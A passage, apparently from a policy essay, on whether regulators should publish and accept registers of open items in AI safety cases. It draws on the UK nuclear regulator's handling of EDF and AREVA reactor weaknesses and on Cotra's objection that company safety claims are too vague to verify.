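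Cotra has a more fundamental objection, that it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases because companies' claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses about the risks, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions. On this view, a register could do harm by focusing attention on the questions the company chose to list.

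In the invented register, for example, the company could close the items on monitoring, capability and security, rehearse its incident response, and truthfully announce that it had resolved four of its five open items. That would sound like 80% of the work, but nobody knows how to resolve the remaining item. Any public statement would need to begin with the use that the evaluators had refused.

Most of the benefits that supporters describe come from publishing a list of gaps, which evaluators could do without accepting anything, as ONR does in its statements on less mature reactor designs. This would avoid most of the danger that critics describe, which comes from the acceptance. But acceptance is also a company's reward for being candid. EDF and AREVA had a strong reason to work through 31 published weaknesses because resolving them would lead to full confirmation. An AI developer that can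 release its model without acceptance has much less reason to help outsiders write the list.
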